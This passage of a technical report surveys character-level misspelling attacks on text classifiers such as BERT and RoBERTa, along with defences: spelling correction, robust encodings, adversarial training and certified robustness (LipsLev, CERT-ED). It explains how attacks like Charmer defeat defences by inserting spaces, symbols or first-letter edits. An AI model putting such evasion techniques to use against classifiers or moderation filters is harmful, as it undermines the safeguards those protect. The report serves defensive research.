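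To build the codes, Jones and colleagues link any two vocabulary words that can turn into the same misspelling. "At" and "abet", for example, can both become "aet". They then sort the vocabulary into groups and give each group one code. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that isn't a permitted misspelling of any vocabulary word gets a special "unknown" code.

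Putting all words in one group would make every attack harmless but leave the classifier with no information to use. If each word had its own code instead, all the information would be preserved, but many misspellings would change the code. Jones and colleagues measure both how much information a grouping preserves and how well its codes withstand misspellings.

Suppose that "at" has a frequency of 0.19 and "abet" a frequency of 0.01, and ignore all other words. The cost in stability is each word's frequency times the number of codes its misspellings can reach:

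- With a shared code, the cost is 0.19 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.20.
- With separate codes, "aet" gets the code of "at", so "abet" can reach two codes. The cost is 0.19 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.21.

Separate codes therefore cost an extra 0.01 in stability. A shared code has a cost in fidelity, because the classifier can't tell the two words apart. For two words with frequencies p and q, the measure that Jones and colleagues use comes to

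2pq / (p + q),

which is 0.019 here. If the two measures have equal weight, separate codes are better. A shared code becomes better once stability has almost twice the weight of fidelity. If both words had a frequency of 0.1, sharing would cost 0.1 in fidelity, about five times as much. It is cheap to merge a rare word with a common one, because the classifier simply learns to treat the code as the common word.

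With these codes, BERT's average accuracy on the six tasks was 71.3%, compared with 35.3% for the word-recognition corrector and 12.2% for a BERT model trained on randomly misspelt text. A sentence and all its permitted misspellings produce only a few sequences of codes, so Jones and colleagues could run the classifier on every one and count a text as correct only if none changed the label. The other two figures come from a greedy search, so a better search could lower them, but it could not lower the 71.3%.

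### The same defences without the attack rules

Earlier tests of both defences used only attacks that followed the strict rules Pruthi and colleagues set for their search. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested five of these rules, which are listed here, each with an invented spelling that breaks it.

- Use only lowercase English letters ("terr!ble").
- Leave the first character of a word alone ("kool").
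- Leave the last character alone ("moviez").
- Don't alter the same word twice ("boooring").
- Don't alter words of fewer than four characters ("baad").

In 2024 they attacked both defences with Charmer, with and without these rules, on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. The accuracies under attack in this table were calculated from the published accuracies and attack success rates.

| | BERT alone | With word recognition | With robust encodings |
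|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews | 92.43% | 88.53% | 83.94% |
| Attack success with the rules | 96.65% | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Accuracy under attack with the rules | 3.1% | 26.3% | 83.1% |
| Attack success without the rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy under attack without the rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Word recognition lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by 3.9 percentage points and robust encodings lower it by 8.5, but robust encodings give almost complete protection as long as the attacker follows the rules. Word recognition did worse here than in the 2019 tests, where it kept accuracy at 75%. But those tests allowed one edit, while Charmer's usual limit on these reviews is ten. Charmer could also substitute any lowercase letter, not just neighbours on the keyboard.

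Without the rules, neither defence protected any reviews. On average, Charmer even needed fewer edits against BERT with word recognition (1.28) than against BERT alone (1.47).

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then removed one rule at a time and kept the other four.

| Rule removed | Success against word recognition | Success against robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
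| Leave the first character alone | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Leave the last character alone | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Don't alter a word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Don't alter short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |

The way robust encodings assign codes may explain why they fail so suddenly. "Dre!dful" isn't a permitted misspelling of any word, so it probably gets the code for unknown strings, and the classifier loses the word. DeepWordBug exploited the same weakness in word-level LSTMs. Inserting a space helps the attacker even more, because it splits one word into two strings, each with its own code. Changing the first letter can also produce a different real word, as when "good" becomes "food".

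The 5.46% figure for altering a word twice may be too low. Two inner substitutions, as in "drxadfxl", should also produce an unknown string. But the first substitution leaves the code and therefore the classifier's loss unchanged, so Charmer's search, which makes one edit at a time, doesn't favor it. An attack that tested pairs of edits in the same word might succeed far more often.

### Which rules would a real attacker follow?

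The rules are based on reading research, which found that people can usually read a word with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. The rules also exclude some edits that change a text's meaning. For example, turning "not" into "now" breaks two rules, because it changes the last letter and the word has only three letters. Without the rules, some of Charmer's successful attacks may therefore produce texts that a person would also label differently. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't ask people to label the altered reviews, so the share of such cases is unknown.

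But the rules protect every word, which an attacker doesn't need to do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a reader can lose one word of a review and still understand the verdict.

The rule about lowercase letters is the least realistic. Disguised insults such as "mor0ns" and the invisible characters in phishing emails both break it. An attacker also has little reason to leave short words unchanged or to stop at one edit per word. Keeping the first and last letters helps readers, so some attackers might do it by choice, but "kool" and "moviez" each change one of those letters and are still easy to read.

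Removing symbols, digits and invisible characters before correcting the spelling probably wouldn't be enough to stop the attacks. In the table, an attack that used only lowercase letters but could alter the first letter of a word still succeeded on 88.93% of reviews against robust encodings and 98.58% against word recognition.

Tests with standard software can make a spelling corrector look more robust than it is. TextAttack's preset for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues includes constraints on short words, repeated changes and stop words. These constraints limit the simulated attacker, so a researcher who uses the preset to test a new corrector may report robustness that does not hold against an attacker who inserts a space.

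### Training on the worst edit

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the text. Ordinary training looks for the model weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(S′), y) over all S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k ].

The expression in square brackets is the attacker's problem from the beginning of this report, so training alternates between two steps. An attack alters a batch of texts to raise the current model's loss, and the training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered texts. The attack must run again after each adjustment, because the worst edits for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones. If the attack is weak, it finds edits that are far from the worst, and the model learns to resist only those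 weaker edits.

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial training. White-box training builds the harmful change into the loss function of a particular model. Black-box training trains a model on adversarial examples without changing the loss function.

Gao and colleagues added 20,000 of DeepWordBug's altered texts to the matching originals and trained their model on the combined set for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell slightly. They don't report running DeepWordBug again on the retrained model. If their model was a word-level LSTM, it couldn't have learned to recognize the misspelled words, because they all become the same unknown token. It could only have learned to rely more on the remaining words, which a new attack would misspell.

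Abad Rocamora and colleagues did attack the retrained models. They trained BERT on SST-2 for one epoch, five times from different starting weights, using Charmer to choose one edit per text. Their loss function, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss on the original text a penalty for how much an edit can change the model's output. For comparison, they trained other models with TextGrad, a gradient-based attack that replaces tokens.

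| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Charmer success, one edit | Accuracy under Charmer, one edit | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 33% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 69% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 26% | 71.36% |

Training with Charmer roughly doubled accuracy under a one-edit attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 5.2 points. It did not help against the synonym attack TextFooler. Training with TextGrad helped against TextFooler but not against Charmer, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by more than twice as much. Training on misspellings such as "dreadfxl" does not prepare a model for synonyms such as "awful" in place of "dreadful", so a defender who expects both attacks would have to train against both.

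The published results also allow a rough comparison with spelling correction. Charmer succeeded on every review that BERT with word recognition had classified correctly, using an average of 1.28 edits. If a share p of these reviews took exactly one edit and the rest took two or more, the average is at least p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p, so p is at least 0.72. A single unrestricted edit therefore defeated word recognition on at least 72% of these reviews. The figure is 64% for BERT with no defence and 20% for BERT trained with Charmer, so word recognition did worse than no defence against unrestricted edits.

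This supports the view of Abad Rocamora and colleagues that adversarial training is the more promising approach, but the evidence covers only one dataset and one model. The model was also tested against the same attack it was trained on, with the same limit of one edit, so the results don't show how it would do against two or three edits. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Charmer needs more than a thousand runs of the classifier to alter an average SST-2 review once. Jones and colleagues object that the training has to be repeated for every new task, while a corrector or a set of codes can be reused for many.

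The gain isn't guaranteed either. In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under one chosen swap from 64.1% to only 69.2%. The two studies used different attacks and training methods, so it's unclear why their gains differ.

### Correction and reasoning in language models

In 2026, Lee and Lee tested several defences for language models on Korean exam questions with random typing errors. In one, they first corrected each question with KoGEC, a model that other researchers had adapted from multilingual translation models. In another, they warned the language model in its instructions that the question might contain errors, and in a third, they had it reason step by step before answering.

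The table gives accuracy on clean questions and on questions with the letters of some syllables out of order, averaged over five error rates.

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Altered, direct answer | Altered, corrected first | Clean, with reasoning | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9% | 38.4% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 41.1% |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
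| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 46.4% | 45.7% | 53.7% | 47.5% |

Correcting the questions with KoGEC beforehand lowered accuracy for three of the four models. KoGEC repaired simple errors but missed others, especially when a typo had produced another valid syllable. It also sometimes rewrote a badly damaged question as a fluent one with a different meaning, such as changing a question about "accounting information" to one about "information". Errors like this can be hard to notice because the corrected text no longer looks damaged.

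The warning had little effect on these questions, but on a set of mathematics problems it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean text from 34.0% to 18.0%.

Reasoning raised every model's accuracy on altered questions, but it also raised accuracy on clean questions, and the gap between the two grew for three of the four models. For example, A.X-3.1-Light's accuracy fell by 3.3 points on misspelled questions when it answered directly and by 5.0 points when it reasoned first.

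Reasoning also takes much more computation, so Lee and Lee built a detector to decide when to use it. The detector is a simple linear classifier that uses the language model's internal state to estimate whether a question contains typing errors. It separated clean from altered questions well, even for kinds of error absent from its training data. Reasoning only on the flagged questions kept most of the accuracy gain on questions with letter errors and cut output length by about 37%.

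The errors in these tests were random, not chosen by an attacker, so the results describe ordinary typing. Zhao and colleagues call for training language models on noisy text. This should help with errors like those in the training data, but an attacker can look for different ones. An attacker could also look for misspellings that change a model's answer without triggering Lee and Lee's detector. The detector was less likely to flag questions with missing spaces. Those errors had little effect on the models, but they show that the detector can miss a text with many edits.

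## Can a classifier be proved robust within a given edit distance?

A classifier can be proved robust, but so far only within short edit distances, and usually with some loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Proofs for small convolutional networks cover one or two character edits on most datasets. For RoBERTa, a method based on random deletion typically covers two to ten word edits, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

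### What a certificate adds to a failed attack

A failed attack can't show that a text is safe from edits the attack didn't try. The spelling defences, for example, failed once Charmer could use edits that earlier attacks had ruled out.

A certificate is a proof that no text within k edits of the original gets a different label, whatever attack produces it. The largest k that the proof covers is the text's certified radius. Certified accuracy at distance k is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least k. For a deterministic proof, it follows that

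certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best possible attack ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

A text without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof method may be too crude to show that it is safe.

A classifier can be proved robust to any single edit of a given text by testing every text one edit away and finding that none changes the prediction. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this exhaustive search for small character-level networks in their 2025 work on certification. It took about 2 seconds for a short film review and more than 16 minutes for a long news article. In all twelve comparisons, accuracy under exhaustive search was less than 0.2 percentage points lower than under Charmer, so Charmer had missed almost no successful single edits on these networks. Exhaustive search was infeasible for two edits.

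An older technique, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each number inside a network can take. It assumes that the input's length is fixed, but insertions and deletions change it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the technique by running the first layers on every text within one edit of the original, but this was as slow as the exhaustive search and less exact.

### How far can one edit move the scores?

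LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose instead, runs the classifier once on the original text. It relies on a limit G on how much one edit can change the gap between two class scores. If g(S) is the gap between the correct class and a wrong one, then for every text S′

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × d(S, S′),

where d is Levenshtein distance. G is called a Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is g(S) / G, rounded down.

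Suppose the top two scores differ by 2.4 and one edit can reduce that gap by at most G = 1. The gap is then at least 1.4 after one edit and at least 0.4 after two, so the label can't have changed. After three edits the lower bound is −0.6, which no longer rules out a different label. The guarantee therefore covers two edits, although three might also be harmless.

With more than two classes, LipsLev repeats the calculation for every wrong class and keeps the smallest result. The class with the second-highest score doesn't always set the limit. If its score is 2.2 below the top score and that gap can shrink by at most 0.7 per edit, the gap can't close within three edits. A class 2.4 below the top score has a lower limit of two edits if its gap can shrink by 1 per edit.

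The method finds G by following one edit through the network. Levenshtein distance works for text, but each layer of the network produces a sequence of vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use an extension called ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. Each layer can multiply the ERP distance by at most a certain factor, and G is the product of these factors. The factors in this example are invented.

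| Layer | What limits the change | Factor | Largest change from one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character embeddings | The longest embedding or the largest distance between two, whichever is greater | 2 | 2 |
| Convolution | The sizes of the filter weights, added over all filter positions | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| ReLU (sets negative values to zero) | Can't increase a difference | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sum over the text | Can't increase the distance | 1 | 2.5 |
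| Class scores | The difference between the two classes' weights | 0.4 | 1 |

The convolution factor is a sum because a filter ten characters wide covers each character in ten overlapping windows, and an edit can affect all of them. Multiplying the factors assumes that the worst case occurs in every layer at once, which keeps the bound valid but often makes it too loose. LipsLev tightens it slightly by considering only replacements of characters that occur in the text.

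### Training a network that the method can certify

This calculation gives no certificates for a network trained in the usual way. On SST-2 film reviews, one such network had a constant G of about 450, so even a one-edit guarantee would have needed a score gap of about 450. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore keep G at 1 or below by dividing each layer's output by its factor during training.

This lowered accuracy on held-out SST-2 reviews from 86.1% to 65.6%, while raising certified accuracy at one edit from 0% to 10.7%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for a large constant to the training loss. In one version, the strongest penalty gave 56.2% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 55.7% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was so close to ordinary accuracy because the network gave almost every review the same label, which an edit could rarely change.

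The main tests used networks with a single convolutional layer that reads lowercase characters. Adding layers lowered both kinds of accuracy. The next table shows averages over three training runs. LipsLev can measure the length of a vector in three ways, and each row uses the one that gave the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One edit, all texts tried | One edit, certified | Two edits, under Charmer | Two edits, certified |
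|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

In the table, the robust accuracy at one edit is exact because it comes from exhaustive search. On AG-News, 62.1% of the texts are safe against any single edit, but LipsLev can certify only 38.8%. At two edits, the true robust accuracy is between 13.9% and 46.5%.

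Fake-News is the exception, although its row covers only 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, a LipsLev network certified 88.9% at one edit, 76.0% at two, 24.1% at five and 4.3% at ten. Length probably helps, since one character usually matters less in a long text. On AG-News and SST-2, the texts LipsLev certified were longer on average than those it didn't, and the exhaustive search showed the same pattern.

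LipsLev took between 0.001 and 0.02 seconds per text on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches, but their published times imply a smaller speedup over the exhaustive search, from about 900 times on SST-2 to about 140,000 times on Fake-News and IMDB.

### Voting over texts with words deleted

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies a vote by the classifier, an approach called randomised smoothing. The program makes many copies of the text and deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability p, for example 90%. The classifier labels every copy, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. The proof uses only the vote shares, so it works with any classifier.

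Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r substituted words. What remains could equally have come from the original text, so the classifier treats it the same way. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − p^r, can produce different votes. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls by 1 − p^r and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The label is therefore safe as long as

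winner's share − runner-up's share > 2 × (1 − p^r).

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = log(1 − (winner's share − runner-up's share) / 2) / log(p), rounded down.

For example, suppose p is 0.9 and the shares are 98% and 2%, which gives a lead of 0.96. Six substitutions can reduce the lead by at most 2 × (1 − 0.9⁶) = 0.94, so the label cannot change. Seven can reduce it by up to 1.04, which is more than the lead, so the guarantee covers up to six substitutions.

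The same radius covers insertions and deletions, although the program only deletes. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues explain in *AdaptDel* (2025) that random deletion can reduce texts of different lengths to the same shorter text, and the proof needs only this overlap. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) identifies substitutions as the worst case because they both lower the bound for the winning class and raise the bound for the runner-up.

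### Why the deletion rate limits the distance

The lead can't be larger than 1, so p^r must be above one half even when every copy gets the same label. This puts a ceiling on the certified radius that depends only on the deletion rate. The table compares the ceiling with results for Spam-assassin emails, which average 228 words, and AG-News items, which average 38.

| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | Spam-assassin accuracy | Median radius | AG-News accuracy | Median radius |
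|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 words | 97.8% | 3 | 93.3% | 2 |
| 90% | 6 words | 97.8% | 6 | 91.7% | 3 |
| 95% | 13 words | 97.8% | 10 | 87.8% | 3 |
| 99% | 68 words | 84.2% | 25 | 25.1% | 0 |

At deletion rates of 80% and 90%, at least half of the Spam-assassin emails reach the highest possible radius, so the method limits the guarantee rather than the classifier. Raising the deletion rate helps as long as the remaining words reveal the label. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of an average AG-News item contain no words, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

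### Results on RoBERTa

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words and tested it on five datasets, including LUN and SatNews, which are used for detecting unreliable and satirical news. These results are for a deletion rate of 90%.

| Dataset | RoBERTa alone | With voting | Median radius | Certified accuracy at that radius | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
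| AG-News | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 words | at least 41.7% | 2.4 s |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words | at least 38.3% | 3.3 s |
| Spam-assassin | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words | at least 47.8% | 3.3 s |
| LUN | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words | at least 48.3% | 4.8 s |
| SatNews | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 words | at least 43.2% | 5.8 s |

The certified accuracy column gives lower bounds calculated from the median radii, so the real figures could be considerably higher. At least half of the texts have the median radius or more, and in the worst case these include every text that the classifier mislabels. For AG-News, where the classifier mislabels 8.3% of texts, the lower bound is 50 − 8.3 = 41.7%.

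Voting reduces accuracy much less than LipsLev's training does, but it needs more computation. Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of RoBERTa, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to estimate the vote shares. Certifying all five test sets took about 250 hours on an A100.

Accuracy drops most on the IMDB film reviews. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while signs of fake news are usually spread through the text. Removing most of the words is therefore less likely to erase the signs of fake news than the sentiment of a review.

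### Certainty and high probability

LipsLev's guarantee is deterministic. The same network and text always give the same radius, and the inequality holds for every text within it.

CERT-ED can't calculate the exact vote shares, because a text of n words has 2^n possible sets of deletions. It estimates them from copies with words deleted at random, using a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for the runner-up. In the experiments, these bounds hold with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the radius too large, not the chance that an attack succeeds. Among 1,000 certified texts, up to 50 could be expected to have an invalid certificate, though a higher confidence level would reduce this number.

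The two guarantees also apply to different classifiers. LipsLev certifies the network that produces the label, while CERT-ED certifies the vote. RoBERTa on its own remains as easy to attack as before. CERT-ED's proof is for a vote over all possible deletions, which a real system can only approximate with a finite sample.

### Counting in words or in characters

CERT-ED's distances aren't directly comparable with LipsLev's, because Huang and colleagues count edits by the word, splitting text at spaces. Changing "dreadful" to "dreadfxl" is one edit, and so is changing it to "wonderful". A radius of six words therefore covers any number of misspellings within six words.

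Edits to spaces make the conversion less favourable. Adding a space to turn "dreadful" into "dread ful" is one character edit but two word edits, a substitution and an insertion. Deleting the space between two words also takes two word edits. No character edit takes more than two, so a radius of six word edits covers any three character edits, or any six that don't add or remove spaces.

CERT-ED can also delete characters and certify character edits directly, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this option on RoBERTa. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried the earlier deletion method that CERT-ED builds on with their own character-level networks, deleting 90% of the characters. On AG-News, the method lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 74.8% to 48.2% and certified only 4.6% of texts at one edit, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev. On SST-2, with the same type of network, it certified 22.4%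 at one edit, compared with 14.6% for LipsLev.

The comparison probably understates how well character deletion can work, since the networks appear not to have been trained on texts with deletions. But classifying a text is also much harder after deleting characters than after deleting words. Deleting 90% of the characters in an average SST-2 review leaves about eleven scattered letters, while deleting 90% of the words in a 230-word review leaves 23 complete words.

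### Certified distances and attack budgets

DeepWordBug's usual limit is 30 edits, far more than most of these certificates cover. Even on Fake-News, LipsLev certified only 4.3% of articles at ten edits. The best attacks need fewer edits, closer to what the certificates cover. Charmer fooled BERT with an average of 1.5 edits on SST-2 and 3.7 on AG News, so a guarantee against two or three edits would rule out many of its successful examples if it covered most texts. But on SST-2, LipsLev certified fewer than 2% of reviews at two edits.

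CERT-ED would need a deletion rate of at least 97.8% to certify thirty word substitutions, since 0.978^30 is just above one half. At that rate, an average AG-News item would keep less than one word, and an IMDB review about five. Thirty substitutions are also enough to change the topic of most AG-News items, so a classifier that kept the same label within that distance would often be wrong.

Since a single edit can turn "not" into "now", a certified accuracy of 100% is undesirable for sentiment even at a distance of one.

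Voting can still help beyond the certified distance. Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset with a version of DeepWordBug from the TextAttack library. Voting raised RoBERTa's accuracy under attack from 43.5% to 56.9% on AG-News, from 30.0% to 49.9% on IMDB and from 80.2% to 94.3% on Spam-assassin. These figures are empirical and carry no guarantee. They may also be too high, because Huang and colleagues counted any attack still running after ten minutes as a failure.

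### Which architectures remain uncovered?

LipsLev covers convolutional networks but not transformers such as BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons:

- Changing one letter can change several tokens, so the proof would need a limit on how far a tokeniser can magnify an edit.
- Transformers that read single characters could avoid this problem, but they have performed poorly on tasks such as classifying IMDB reviews character by character.
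- The usual attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no factor to multiply.

Other forms of attention do have such a constant. But *LipShiFT* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, notes that the constant for one of them depends on input size, which makes a tight bound hard to get. It instead replaces attention with a simpler operation that shifts part of the data between positions. The later surveys report no extension of LipsLev to text transformers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents LipsLev as a method for convolutional text classifiers, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls it a first step into language.

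Randomised smoothing already works with transformers, and recent work has mostly improved the guarantee. AdaptDel varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, so a long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short news item. This complicates the proof, because an insertion or deletion changes the length and therefore the rate. Huang and colleagues solve this by calculating the worst case for each possible combination of edits.

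The AdaptDel paper reports an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts covered by a certificate. In the CERT-ED results, each additional word edit multiplied the number of texts by roughly one to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reuses the CERT-ED certificate and adds a separate one for insertions. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models against synonym substitution, so its guarantee doesn't cover misspellings.

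| Architecture | Deterministic proof for any character edit | Proof with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level CNN | Yes, best with one layer | Yes, for character edits |
| LSTM | No, only for limited kinds of change | Possible, but not tested here |
| BERT and RoBERTa | No | Yes for RoBERTa, with edits counted in words |
| Large language models | No | For synonyms only |
| Byte-level transformers | No | Possible, but not tested here |

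In principle, a large language model could replace RoBERTa in CERT-ED without any change to the proof. But at the same sample sizes, certifying a single text would take 5,000 runs of the model, and the model would have to classify texts with most of their words missing.
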